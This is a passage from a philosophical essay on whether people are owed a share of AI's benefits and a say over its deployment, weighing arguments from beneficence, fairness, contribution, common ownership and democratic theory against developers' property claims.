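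A better reply, at least for systems that already exist, is that sharing a model has a separate cost from building it. A developer that gives free access to someone who could never have paid spends money on computing but loses no sale. The computing cost can be small even in absolute terms, particularly for an older or smaller model. The reply is weaker before a system exists, because investors who expect a heavy duty to share may decide not to fund its development.

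Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard the argument as fully general and without a cap. It does apply to any sort of benefit, but it doesn't guarantee that every person gets one. Suppose a developer has $1 million to add one language to its model, and must choose between a language with a million speakers and one with a thousand, spoken on a remote island. If each speaker would gain equally, the consequentialist always picks the larger language, and the islanders may never get anything. The words "extraordinarily good" in the weaker version also set a threshold. Curing blindness easily meets it, but a slightly better writing assistant for people who are already comfortable meets it only if a great many small gains can add up to an extraordinary one.

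### Who could complain?

A more serious problem is that the argument concludes with what developers ought to do, while the Central Claim is about what people are entitled to. On Hohfeld's account, a claim requires a duty owed to the person who holds it. Many duties to do good do not seem to be owed to particular people. A wealthy woman may have a duty to give to charity, but if she pays for malaria nets, she has not withheld anything she owed to people who needed eye surgery.

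Suppose that a hundred million people would each gain equally from free access to a model, and the developer can afford to serve ten million. The developer does wrong if it serves no one, but if it serves ten million chosen by lottery, it has done all it could and the other ninety million have no complaint. It is hard to see, then, how each of the hundred million could have had a claim to access. Each may have had a claim to fair consideration, such as a ticket in the lottery, but that is only a claim to a chance of benefiting.

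Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not explain how a duty to do good becomes something owed to each person. They introduce beneficence by saying that morality involves more than rights and duties of the minimal kind, which suggests that beneficence is not a source of rights, yet they then write of the "claims" it generates. In their closing overview, they say that developers have "good moral reason" to produce the better outcome. That is easier to defend, but a person can have a good reason to do something that nobody is entitled to.

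One possible response is that software is cheap to copy, so a developer may be able to serve all hundred million people. It would then have no choice about whom to help, and anyone left out could ask why. This removes the lottery but not the whole difficulty, because a duty can leave no room for choice and still be owed to nobody. The owner of a great painting may have a duty not to burn it without owing that duty to each person who might have enjoyed seeing it.

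Alternatively, a consequentialist could argue that a legal entitlement would do more good than leaving developers to choose, since people with enforceable claims can plan around them and are harder to ignore. If so, beneficence is a reason to create an entitlement, as a government might create a pension. But people would then hold the claim only once the law existed and on the terms it set, whereas the Central Claim is that they already have a moral claim.

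A duty of beneficence does not settle who should control deployment. A consequentialist would give the public a say only if that led to better decisions. Until the public has a say, the duty leaves the developer to judge how to do the most good. This fits well with the idea that outsiders should benefit without having control, but it would take a further argument to show that they are entitled to the benefits.

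### The luck of birth

The third argument begins with the size of the differences between countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. In a country that produces less than $1,000 per person a year, almost nobody can earn the average income of a rich country, however hard they work.

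1. It is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.
2. Place of birth largely determines people's life chances, and nobody chooses it.
3. This unfairness gives those who are better placed a responsibility to help remedy it.
4. The distribution of advanced technology has a large effect on people's life chances.
5. So those who are better placed have a responsibility to use advanced technology to make life chances fairer.

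Philosophers call the view behind the first premise luck egalitarianism. It would support giving Infirm more than the argument from human rights does. His inability to work is bad luck, so his claim extends beyond 30 and grows with the harvest, although Able might keep something extra for his labour.

Many people accept the first two premises but doubt the third. They agree that the world is unfair but think duties of justice arise only when someone has wronged others or shares institutions with them. A software engineer in Toronto, for example, did not cause malaria in Chad. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that there are strong moral reasons to support fairer outcomes, and that people treat fairness as important in ordinary life. They add that luck need not be the only ground of justice, and they rely heavily on a separate argument about the institutions of the world economy. Fairness supports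 a claim of entitlement better than beneficence does. A complaint of unfairness belongs to a particular person who is worse off than others for no good reason, so if the third premise is true, it is natural to think that somebody owes that person a remedy.

The argument has more trouble covering everyone. Suppose three people have life prospects of 20, 50 and 80 on some common scale, purely because of where they were born, and AI produces 30 units of benefit to share among them. Giving all 30 to the first person reduces the inequality most and leaves the three at 50, 50 and 80. The other two receive nothing and cannot call that unfair, but under the Central Claim they are owed something too.

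It is therefore hard to use any of the three arguments to support a claim by a comfortable office worker in Denmark. Her basic needs are met and she was lucky in her birth, so human rights and fairness give her no outstanding claim. Beneficence may give developers a reason to help her, but she cannot demand that they do.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the claim has no cap because it exists wherever people's prospects differ through luck. It would still end if everyone's prospects were equal, and return if a new technology reached only some people. A developer could also avoid adding to the unfairness by destroying its model so that nobody gained, because the unfairness depends on how people compare with each other. Nearly everyone would think this a terrible way to satisfy a claim to benefit, but explaining why requires the idea, which comes from beneficence, that it is good for people to be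 better off.

### Money or technology

If the aim is to give people fairer chances in life, transferring money might work as well as transferring technology, or better. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise this objection themselves and give three replies. First, access to earlier technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the internet greatly influenced which countries prospered, and AI may have effects at least as large. Second, technology changes people's later opportunities, because economies and institutions grow up around it. Third, rich countries could reduce the inequality by sending much more money, but they are not, and the responsibility may then pass to whoever is able to act.

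They add in a footnote that access to technology may be part of being treated as an equal. Adam Smith observed that a person in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame, and some technologies may be needed for the same reason now. Unlike the shirt, a model that its developer refuses to sell can't be bought, so the case for providing technology instead of cash seems strongest for systems that are not on the market. Satisfying the claim in those cases would also interfere most with the developer's control over deployment.

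The objection does little to weaken the Central Claim, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow developers to satisfy it with money from AI profits. But it raises doubt about whether the claim is specifically about AI. If oil-producing states agreed to pay for everything that fair life chances require, AI developers would, on this argument, owe very little unless their technology created new inequalities. The reply that other people are failing to act raises the same doubt, since it treats AI as one of several sources of help, which matters more because the others have fallen short. To show that people have a claim on AI in particular, an argument would have to connect them to the technology itself, for example through something they or their ancestors contributed to it.

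## Claims based on contribution and shared inheritance, and the developers' own claims

AI developers depend on other people's work, such as centuries-old mathematics, government-funded research and text that strangers wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance and ongoing work the global tree of knowledge. They give two arguments that developers owe something in return for using it, one based on what earlier generations left behind and the other on what people contribute now.

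### An inherited practice

In the first argument, science is a practice that people have kept going for generations with a common purpose, which Francis Bacon described in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate". One of its norms is that people who draw on the shared stock of knowledge should add to it. A developer that makes a fortune from this knowledge and gives nothing back breaks that norm.

Researchers usually add to the stock of knowledge by publishing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this may not be enough for AI. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, though a developer can still offer safe tools and services based on them. Even when publication is safe, they think a developer does more for science by spending some of its returns on the health and education of people who will continue scientific work. Research on "lost Einsteins" suggests that many people worldwide would have produced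 important inventions if they had grown up with the means to become inventors.

This shows that developers should give something back, but it is less clear that they owe it to each person. Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and its rivals have used it ever since. If developers owe science, Google could say that it gave back a large part of what it owed by publishing the design, although people in a village without electricity got nothing from that.

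The argument would support the Central Claim if science were like a family trust, where each grandchild named in the trust can complain if the trustee keeps the income. But science had no founder who could set its terms, and many scientists have worked for money, fame or their own governments.

The second argument is based on present contributions. A breakthrough in AI requires an educated workforce, power grids, minerals and a functioning system of world trade. Miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers all help supply these, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone who contributes to an effort should get something back from it.

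An obvious reply is that these people have already been paid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that developers pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but they doubt that contributors generally get a fair return. Their doubt is plausible for a miner who earns a few dollars a day, but less so for a well-paid electrician who maintains the power lines to a data centre. The electrician's position seems similar to that of a carpenter who builds a desk for a novelist and has no claim on the royalties.

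### Debts that nobody agreed to

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argues against debts of this kind. Suppose a man's neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to play records, read the news and tell stories over it. The man sometimes opens his window to listen. Nozick thinks the man has no obligation to take his turn when it comes after 138 days, because he may value a year of broadcasts less than a day of his own time. Nozick also thinks people may not throw books into a stranger's house and then demand payment. He concludes that inherited institutions and language do not create a "general floating debt" that society can collect.

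Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the man at the window benefits passively, while AI developers make an industrial-scale effort to extract value from public knowledge. If the man chose to record every broadcast, when he could have left them alone, and sold the recordings for $1 million, it would seem much more reasonable to say he owed his neighbours something.

But active use cannot be enough to create a debt. A builder who uses Pythagoras's theorem to lay out a square corner uses it actively and charges for the work, but owes no one for the theorem. The reply also leaves open who may collect the debt. Most of the people who built up the stock of knowledge are dead, and Nozick thought it especially clear that one group cannot demand payment for benefits that a different group provided at no cost.

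Some of the benefits do have a cost. AI companies use crawlers to copy web pages, and *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) describes how this traffic has raised costs for organisations such as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia therefore has a good claim to be reimbursed, which a farmer who has never edited an article does not share.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that Nozick was asking what other people may enforce. A developer could have a duty of fairness that nobody has the right to enforce. (Nozick rejected both the principle of fairness, at least as earlier philosophers had stated it, and its enforcement.) An unenforceable duty might be enough for the Central Claim, which is a moral claim, but it would not justify taxing a developer that refused to pay.

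### Fishers, farmers and small children

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that some people, such as fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands, seem not to have contributed to AI. They answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution to human knowledge, so the best practical policy is to make sure everyone benefits.

That may be good policy, but it does not give everyone a claim. Suppose a shop overcharges 950 of its 1,000 customers and then loses the receipts. Refunding all 1,000 could be fairest, but the shop never owed anything to the 50 it charged correctly. We also know that a two-year-old has contributed nothing to AI. For children, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest investing in the future health of the knowledge system, a proposal that draws on their first argument.

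A claim to AI's benefits could rest on the view that knowledge is an inheritance belonging to everyone. A child can inherit part of her grandmother's house without having laid a brick, and on this view she and the islander are heirs to human knowledge as much as the engineers at an AI company are. But an heir who moves into the house limits how the others can use it, while a developer who uses calculus leaves it available to everyone. The other heirs to knowledge therefore need to explain what they have lost, or why they are owed something even if they have lost nothing.

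### Training data

Many people's most direct contribution to AI is the data developers used to train it. Furendal thinks licensing could compensate some of them. The artist Greg Rutkowski had uploaded fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually useful for training. In 2022 people noticed that image generators often imitated his style, so he can point to both particular works and a particular effect.

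Licensing works much less well for behavioural data, the records people leave as they use apps and websites. One person's data are practically worthless unless combined with many other people's. Most people who sell their data through companies set up for the purpose can earn only $5 to $15 a month.

A suitable contract is also hard to write. Programmers began answering each other's questions on the forum Stack Overflow in 2008, and the company that runs it later sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, the company pointed to a clause in its terms that made their answers its property. Many contributors had accepted that clause without knowing that anyone would use their answers this way.

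Furendal therefore prefers to think of data as a digital commons, a resource that people own together. People then have a claim as co-owners even if they have written nothing, so the islander is included. But Furendal concludes only that developers owe fair compensation, which a basic income or a capital grant might provide while the companies remain privately owned.

Furendal also considers the objection that copying data does not use them up. On this view, data are like a stream on which AI companies build power stations. Each company owns the electricity it makes, and the water flows on for others to use. Furendal replies that the first companies took the data when they were uniquely cheap, before AI-generated text filled the web and made it worse for training. Models have kept improving since Furendal wrote in 2024, so the fear that they would deteriorate now seems exaggerated. But developers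 are spending more and more on data of their own, which fits the suggestion that the early data were unusually cheap.

The astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI to the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners fenced off fields and commoners generally lost their rights to use them. Williams concedes that AI, in a narrow sense, leaves the existing commons untouched, and that it gives something back, including many new mathematical results. The comparison is stronger where AI damages the system that maintains the commons, since volunteers then lose something even though the commons stays open. Low-quality AI submissions have overwhelmed volunteers, and Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with the help of language models.

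### Dividing the credit

It is hard to say how much of a model's value comes from its data. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) examined 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated that paying people to produce the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

Williams takes this result to mean that the training material accounts for most of the models' value. But an estimate of what text would cost to produce does not measure how much the text adds to a model. If a developer could discard half the text and get a model that was nearly as good, that half added little, however much work went into it.

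The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, assigns credit by what each participant adds to a project. A participant's credit is the extra value that appears when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

Suppose a model is worth 1 and can exist only if the developer and at least 50 of 99 data contributors take part. Without the contributors there would be no model, but if only one of them drops out, the model is still worth 1 because 98 remain. Adding up the loss from each contributor's departure alone therefore gives zero, which understates what the 99 contribute together.

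In a random order, the number of contributors who join before the developer is equally likely to be any of the 100 values from 0 to 99. The developer's arrival completes the model if that number is 50 or more, which is true for 50 of the values, so the developer gets half the credit. In the other cases a contributor's arrival completes the model, so the 99 contributors share the other half and get 1/198 each.

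The split changes with how easily each side can be replaced.

| What the model needs | Credit to developers | Credit to all contributors |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and 10 of 99 contributors | 90% | 10% |
| The developer and 50 of 99 contributors | 50% | 50% |
| The developer and 90 of 99 contributors | 10% | 90% |
| Either of two developers and 50 of 99 contributors | About 25% between them | About 75% |

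Most of the credit goes to the developer if data are plentiful, but to the contributors if a second developer could have built the same model. A developer that argues it owes less because text on the web is abundant should therefore accept that it owes more because rival developers are also abundant.

These numbers measure credit, and a further moral premise is needed to show that people are owed something for it. The sums per person may also be small. If a model earned $20 billion and half the credit was split equally among five billion people, each person's share would be $2. Anyone who adds nothing to any possible combination of contributors gets a Shapley value of zero, so the method does not support a claim for the two-year-old.

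### Common ownership of the earth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the argument from contribution may not cover everyone unless humanity also owns some of the natural resources that go into technology. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth in its uncultivated state was the common property of the human race. In his view, farmers owned the improvements they made but owed compensation to everyone who had lost access to the land. He proposed paying each person £15 at the age of 21.

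Later philosophers disagree about what the co-owners should get. Hillel Steiner would give everyone an equal share of the value of natural resources. Mathias Risse, in *On Global Justice* (2012), defends a weaker form of common ownership that guarantees people an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs. The claim under Risse's version would end at about the same point as the claim from human rights. Steiner's version has no such limit, and its claimants include the child, the islander and the office worker in Denmark.

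The difficulty with Steiner's version is that each person's share would be small. Nozick cites an estimate by David Friedman that undeveloped land and raw materials account for at most 5 percent of US national income. The figure is from 1973, and it leaves out wealth that people built up from such income in the past. If 5 percent of a developer's $20 billion revenue came from natural resources, that would be $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. Even if the proportion were ten times higher, each person would get only $1.25.

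Catholic social teaching applies a similar idea to much more than land. It holds that God intended the earth's goods for the whole human family and that private property, though legitimate, is always subordinate to that purpose. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV includes patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data among these goods. If AI itself is one of them, people could claim a share in AI, not only in the metals in its chips.

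Paine's reasoning applies to the soil because nobody made it, so it does not extend to algorithms, which people did make. Leo can include both because, in the Church's tradition, property is a way of managing goods so that they serve everyone better. A reader who doesn't believe in God could accept that view of property, but the argument would then rest mainly on a theory of what property is for, and common ownership of the earth would add little to it.

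### The rules of the world economy

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fifth argument starts from the injustice of global economic institutions and does not depend on how AI was made. Pogge, who proposed the resources dividend, imagines that people discover a very poor population on Venus whom they could help cheaply. Ignoring the Venusians would be a failure of beneficence but not an injustice, because nobody on Earth contributed to their poverty.

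Pogge thinks the world's poor are in a different position, for three reasons. Rich countries shape the economic rules and impose them on everyone else. A feasible alternative set of rules would not leave so many people so poor. And the inequality doesn't come from natural disasters or genetic handicaps, since the poor would do as well as anyone if they had been born into better circumstances. One of the existing rules lets whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources. A general who has just seized power can sell the country's copper to a buyer, who becomes its legal owner, and spend the money on weapons.

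Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that the world economy resembles a state in ways that matter for justice. It involves large-scale cooperation, has rules that institutions enforce, and deeply affects people who never chose to take part. They think technology developers have a special reason to help correct its injustices, because developers profit from these arrangements and have an unusually powerful means of improving living standards.

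This argument avoids Nozick's objection because developers would be helping to repair an injustice that benefits them, not repaying gifts. It also explains better than beneficence does why the poor have a complaint of their own. But the office worker in Denmark probably gains from the current rules, so she would have no claim under this argument, and nobody would have one if the rules became just.

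How much poverty the rules cause is also disputed. Pogge reports that average income in high-income countries rose by 52.7 percent between 1990 and 2001, while consumption rose by about 20 percent for the median person in the world and fell by 7.3 percent for the poorest 1 percent. Many countries, mostly in Asia, have since greatly reduced poverty under broadly similar rules, which suggests domestic policy matters too.

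As with the luck of birth, it is hard to see why the debt is specifically about AI, since a carmaker that buys metal from the same mines also profits from the rules. The connection would be closer if AI made the injustice worse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made by joining the world economy.

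### What the developers can claim

Developers have a serious case for keeping what they earn. Text had been on the web for decades before anyone turned it into a useful language model, and doing so took years of skilled work. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent about $190 million on training Gemini Ultra, its main model in 2023, or $630 million including salaries. The investors who fund such work agreed to risk losing everything, and nobody who now asks for a share offered to cover part of the losses if the project failed. The developers' revenue also comes from customers who choose to pay.

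Giving the public a share of AI companies also affects the incentive to invest. Suppose ten groups of investors each put $10 billion into a different AI company, and they expect one company to end up worth $120 billion and the other nine to be worth nothing. The average return is $12 billion. If the public took half of the successful company, the average would fall to $6 billion, and nobody would invest. If the public took a tenth, investors would still expect a small profit, and at one sixth they would expect to break even.

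If the successful company were worth $1 trillion, however, the public could take half and still leave an average return of $50 billion. The argument from incentives therefore limits the size of the public's share and affects when it should start, but does not rule out a public share.

The arguments from effort and risk have similar limits. They are good reasons to give developers more than other people, which the Central Claim allows. But luck also plays a part in discovery, as when mould landed in the dish that led to penicillin. And if bearing risk earns a return, people outside the company may also have a claim, because advanced AI exposes them to dangers that they, unlike the investors, never agreed to bear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list this exposure as another possible ground for payment.

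A stronger argument for developers comes from the theory of property. John Locke held that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. Nozick defends a weaker version, which requires only that taking a thing does not make others worse off by ending their freedom to use it. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, because others could have drunk from it. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals and would have had no drug without him.

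An AI developer looks more like the researcher than the owner of the water hole, because the web is still there after the developer has copied it. Even an illustrator who loses work to an image generator has no complaint under the proviso, since Nozick excludes losses that come from competition. He would also limit patents to roughly the time someone else would have taken to make the same invention. That limit would affect AI developers little, because their rivals are free to build their own models.

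If Nozick is right, a developer owes outsiders only compensation for making them worse off in the relevant way. Suppose a farmer's income is 10 both before and after a model is built, while the developer gains 1,000. The developer owes the farmer nothing. If the farmer's income instead falls to 9 because the developer took away something he had been free to use, the developer owes him 1.

This is the only one of the developers' arguments that would rule out even a small share, and it is open to doubt. Nozick admits that he has not settled what to compare people's situation with. He compares private ownership with a world in which nobody owns the thing. G. A. Cohen objected that other possible arrangements should count as well. Suppose a rule that developers pay a small share would leave the farmer with 12. It is not obvious why he should accept 10 just because he would also have had 10 without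 the model.

Ownership also imposes duties on other people. A developer can keep a model secret without anybody's permission, but when it says that no one may use a leaked copy, it is claiming that everyone else has a duty not to use one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask how one party's work could create that duty. One answer, based on the proviso, is that the duty leaves nobody worse off. People who find this sufficient will reject the Central Claim, and those who don't can still give developers the largest share.

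### Does contribution earn control?

Contributors to a product usually get paid without gaining any control over it. A miller who sells flour to a bakery has no say in what the bakery makes. People who provide money sometimes get control, depending on the terms. Shareholders, for example, can usually vote on company decisions, while bondholders usually can't.

Most people who supplied training data had no chance to negotiate terms. In the example with 99 contributors, no single person could have stopped the model by refusing, but any 50 together could have. They lost that power once the developer had the data.

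Some programmers did set terms in advance. The GNU General Public License, which Williams discusses, lets people use and change a program but requires them to release any derivative work under the same licence. This gives programmers who use it lasting influence over what others do with their work, but no say in when anyone releases a product.

Indigenous communities have gone further. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, making a collection of recordings open to everyone can violate the authority of the community that made them. The community may refuse to let a developer use its recordings, but this doesn't give it control over the deployment of a model trained on other material.

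Leo also writes that data are the product of many contributors and that people should find ways to manage them as a shared good, "in a spirit of participation". He rejects the assumption that technical power automatically gives anyone the right to govern, and that applies to the developers. They can cite their own contribution as the reason they should decide how to deploy AI only if contribution earns control as well as payment, and in that case the data contributors in the example could ask for half the votes.

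## Whether people affected by AI are also owed a say over deployment

Someone who contributed nothing to an AI system may still be affected by it. Many people think this gives her a right to a say in how the developer deploys it, though they disagree about what kind of say. Suppose a developer plans to release a model that would affect 10,000 people, and ten of them object. Their options would depend on the kind of say they have.

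| Form of say | Who decides | What the ten objectors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual veto | Each person alone | Any one of them can stop the release |
| Collective vote | The majority | Vote against it, and lose unless they persuade about 5,000 others |
| Regulation by elected government | Officials who apply the law | Lobby, or vote for another party at the next election |
| Representation | A board or council with members who speak for the affected people | Take the objection to a member, whom the others may outvote |
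| Right to contest | The developer, subject to later review | Demand a review, and a remedy if the decision wronged them |

A few people can also hold vetoes on behalf of everyone else. Before a rocket launch, each station must report that it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that somebody should have the same authority over advanced AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that an AI company could issue a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop certain violations of the company's mission.

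### One refusal in ten thousand

If one person vetoes the deployment of a medical model that would help 9,999 patients, her refusal denies the benefit to all of them. They can reasonably ask why her refusal should outweigh their consent. A veto also favours the status quo. A healthy person can block a treatment and lose nothing, while a sick person cannot force the developer to release it.

Unanimous agreement is also very unlikely in a large group, even when almost everyone is in favour. If each of the 10,000 people independently refuses with probability 0.001, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's probability of refusing would have to be below one in 14,000. With eight billion people, even a one-in-a-billion probability of refusing would leave only about one chance in 3,000 that everyone agreed.

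People do not decide independently. If a model is obviously useful, they will tend to agree, which makes unanimity more likely than these figures indicate. But a veto is worth money to its holder, so some people who like the release will refuse consent in the hope of being paid, as landowners do when a town wants to buy land for a park.

The calculation is a much weaker objection to a veto held by only a few people. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations independently vetoed 1 percent of releases, about 14 percent of releases would go ahead. If ten inspectors did the same, about 90 percent would. The unanimity problem is therefore a strong reason not to give everyone a veto, but it does little to justify letting only the developer stop a release.

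It also doesn't count against majority voting, because ten objectors in 10,000 could not block a majority. The problem with majority voting is that the majority can ignore how its decision affects everyone else. A release that gave 5,001 people $100 each and cost the other 4,999 people $1,000 each would pass if everyone voted in their own interest.

### Expertise and responsibility

Developers usually know far more about their models than the public does, and some of what they know is hard to share. When Anthropic was deciding whether to release Claude Mythos Preview, it could hardly have given voters the details of unpatched security flaws without also helping attackers.

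Expertise covers only part of the decision, though a vote by badly informed people could go wrong. An engineer can estimate that a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing, but has no special authority to decide whether the people downstream should live with that chance. Kasy (2025) similarly argues in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* that people can debate what AI systems optimise without understanding the technical details. Patients do not need to know how a hospital's scheduling model works to have a view on whether it should minimise the average wait or the longest one.

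Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law controls agencies that are more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them. It does so partly because an agency may drift from the goals the legislature gave it. Caputo draws lessons for handing government work to AI systems, but the point also applies to AI companies. A court can ask whether an environmental agency considered the evidence and stayed within its powers without knowing more chemistry than the agency does.

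The developers also argue that whoever answers for the outcome should make the decision. If thousands of people can block a release, nobody in particular is to blame when a useful model arrives a year late. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this worry seriously and want a named person to be responsible for every important decision, because it can become unclear who is responsible when a committee decides. But they also want an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a system. The two requirements are reasonably compatible, just as a pilot is responsible for a flight even though air traffic control can refuse permission to take off.

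A further difficulty is that developers can't pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release that would earn it $5 billion, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the gain. But the company can lose at most its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and on average it gains $4 billion from the release. In such cases, responsibility is a poor argument for leaving the choice to the company, since other people would bear most of the damage.

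### The people a decision affects

The most direct argument for giving people a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. Kasy relies on something like it to argue that people should have a say over the algorithmic decisions that affect them.

The principle that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them is too broad as stated. Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. A defender of the principle can answer that some decisions are a person's own business, however much others care about them. That seems right, but it is hard to see the release of an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people as that kind of decision.

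The principle also leaves the size of the group unclear. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. He concluded that the principle, strictly applied, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That result is awkward for a local decision, such as where a town council should put a bus stop, but it may be correct for advanced AI.

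Even when there is agreement on who is affected, those people have very different amounts at stake. Suppose a translation model would cost 1,000 translators $40,000 a year each and save a million customers $30 a year each. The translators would lose $40 million a year and the customers would gain $30 million, but in an equal vote the customers would win by a thousand to one. People who accept the all-affected principle still have to decide whether a larger stake should bring more votes, or whether the translators need some other protection, such as compensation.

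A narrower principle gives people a say only over decisions they have to obey. Furendal draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a business. But Dahl was thinking mainly of workers, who have to follow their managers' orders. His comparison is therefore a better argument for giving votes to an AI company's staff than to outsiders. Staff would represent everyone else imperfectly because, as the Collective Intelligence Project notes, a few of them may make a great deal of money.

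Outsiders sometimes have to accept a model's decisions, for instance when a bank uses a model to refuse a loan or a court uses one to set bail. The narrower principle seems to apply in these cases. But the bank and the court chose to use the model, so it is more natural for outsiders to ask for a say over how they use it than over the developer's decision to release it.

Kasy argues that people gain little protection by refusing to let anyone use their data. If a health insurer learns from 100,000 volunteers that a certain combination of habits predicts an expensive disease, it can turn down a woman with those habits even though she never shared her records. Privacy techniques can hide each volunteer's identity and still let the insurer learn the pattern.

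Kasy concludes that control over AI has to be collective. A ballot every four years would not be enough, so Kasy suggests jury-like panels of randomly chosen people who would meet regularly to make decisions. Another possibility is liquid democracy, in which each person can vote on an issue directly or pass the vote to someone else. Kasy's argument supports a say over deployment but hardly a veto, since it shows how little one person's refusal can achieve.

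### Well paid and dependent

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, think that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them today, calls this domination. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order he dislikes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

Suppose an AI company pays every adult in a small country $500 a month out of generosity but could stop whenever it liked. On the republican view, the payments do not make the residents free. Residents may avoid criticising the company, and would have reason to, even if it had never threatened anyone.

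A benefit claim that courts will enforce removes part of this problem, because the company then owes the $500 and cannot withhold it over a critical newspaper article. The company may still be able to withdraw a model that the country's clinics depend on, or change the advice the model gives their patients. Someone can therefore have a secure income from AI and still be subject to the developer's decisions in other respects. This dependence is much weaker if the clinics can switch to a rival's model.

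Republicans do not generally conclude that everyone should have a veto, because a veto can itself be used to dominate others. In Cohen's example, Infirm could starve Able by refusing to let him farm. A vote, by contrast, gives each person very little power. Nozick imagined a slave whose 10,000 masters eventually let him vote with them on what he must do. His vote matters only if the others tie, and even if they all voted by tossing coins, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

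For this reason Pettit emphasizes people's ability to contest decisions. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability "to revoke consent" after an AI system is in use. It proposes letting the public report problems and then raise them collectively. One patient who gets bad advice from a model can't tell whether it was a fluke. A developer would find 400 similar reports hard to dismiss, but the reports protect people only if somebody is required to act on them.

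### The "Right to AI"

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose that people and communities should be entitled to shape the AI systems that affect them, including their objectives, their data and the risks they may impose. They call this a "power right" and contrast it with narrower rights to an explanation or to challenge a particular result. They model it on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", under which residents, as well as planners and property owners, shape the place where they live.

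They give four arguments for involving the public. The public should take part in decisions that affect it. Minority values may disappear from systems trained on large datasets. A few companies that filter everyone's information could narrow what people think. Society produces the data, so it should help govern how the data are used. They then describe four tiers of public involvement.

- **Consumer-based.** People use the product and perhaps fill in a survey.
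- **Private organisation-led.** A company takes some public input but keeps the decisions.
- **Government-controlled.** Public agencies set binding rules, and may overlook local knowledge.
- **Citizen-controlled.** Citizens' assemblies oversee deployment, and communities may own training data through trusts or cooperatives.

A person with only a benefit claim could be in the lowest tier, no matter how much money she received. Even the highest tier need not give her a veto. In fields such as healthcare and aviation, Mushkani and colleagues expect communities to set the values and objectives while specialists handle technical matters. Some critics fear that citizens' bodies would lack expertise or entrench local prejudices. Mushkani and colleagues reply that local bodies could work alongside central regulation that maintains broad standards, and that well-designed conflict resolution can limit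 their biases.

Their evidence comes from nine projects. In one, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm sent more donations than the human-led method had to organisations serving poorer areas with less access to food. In another project, speakers of African languages helped create translation data and benchmarks for more than 30 languages.

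These results are good evidence that ordinary people can help design a useful system. But the food project had a definite task and a fairly small group of people with an obvious interest in it. None of the nine projects let citizens decide whether a company should release a general-purpose model worldwide. One of the nine, a survey of 1,500 people from different countries, found cultural disagreements about how AI should behave. Communities can settle some of these by adapting a model locally, but they can't each decide separately whether the developer releases it.

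### Power over governments

Furendal's strongest democratic argument is that AI companies could undermine democracy. Voters already influence AI indirectly by electing governments that regulate it, but companies may be able to weaken that regulation if they become rich enough.

Companies can influence policy most obviously by lobbying, but Furendal also describes a less visible influence, where a government drops a policy because it expects companies to react badly. Suppose a country considers a 10 percent tax on AI revenue, and its largest developer employs 5,000 people who could work just as well across the border. The government might drop the tax for fear that the developer would move, even if the developer says nothing. Sharing the developer's profits more widely would not remove this power, and new regulation might fail for the same reason as the tax. Furendal therefore thinks collective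 ownership has a better chance, because it could give the public's representatives a part in the companies' decisions.

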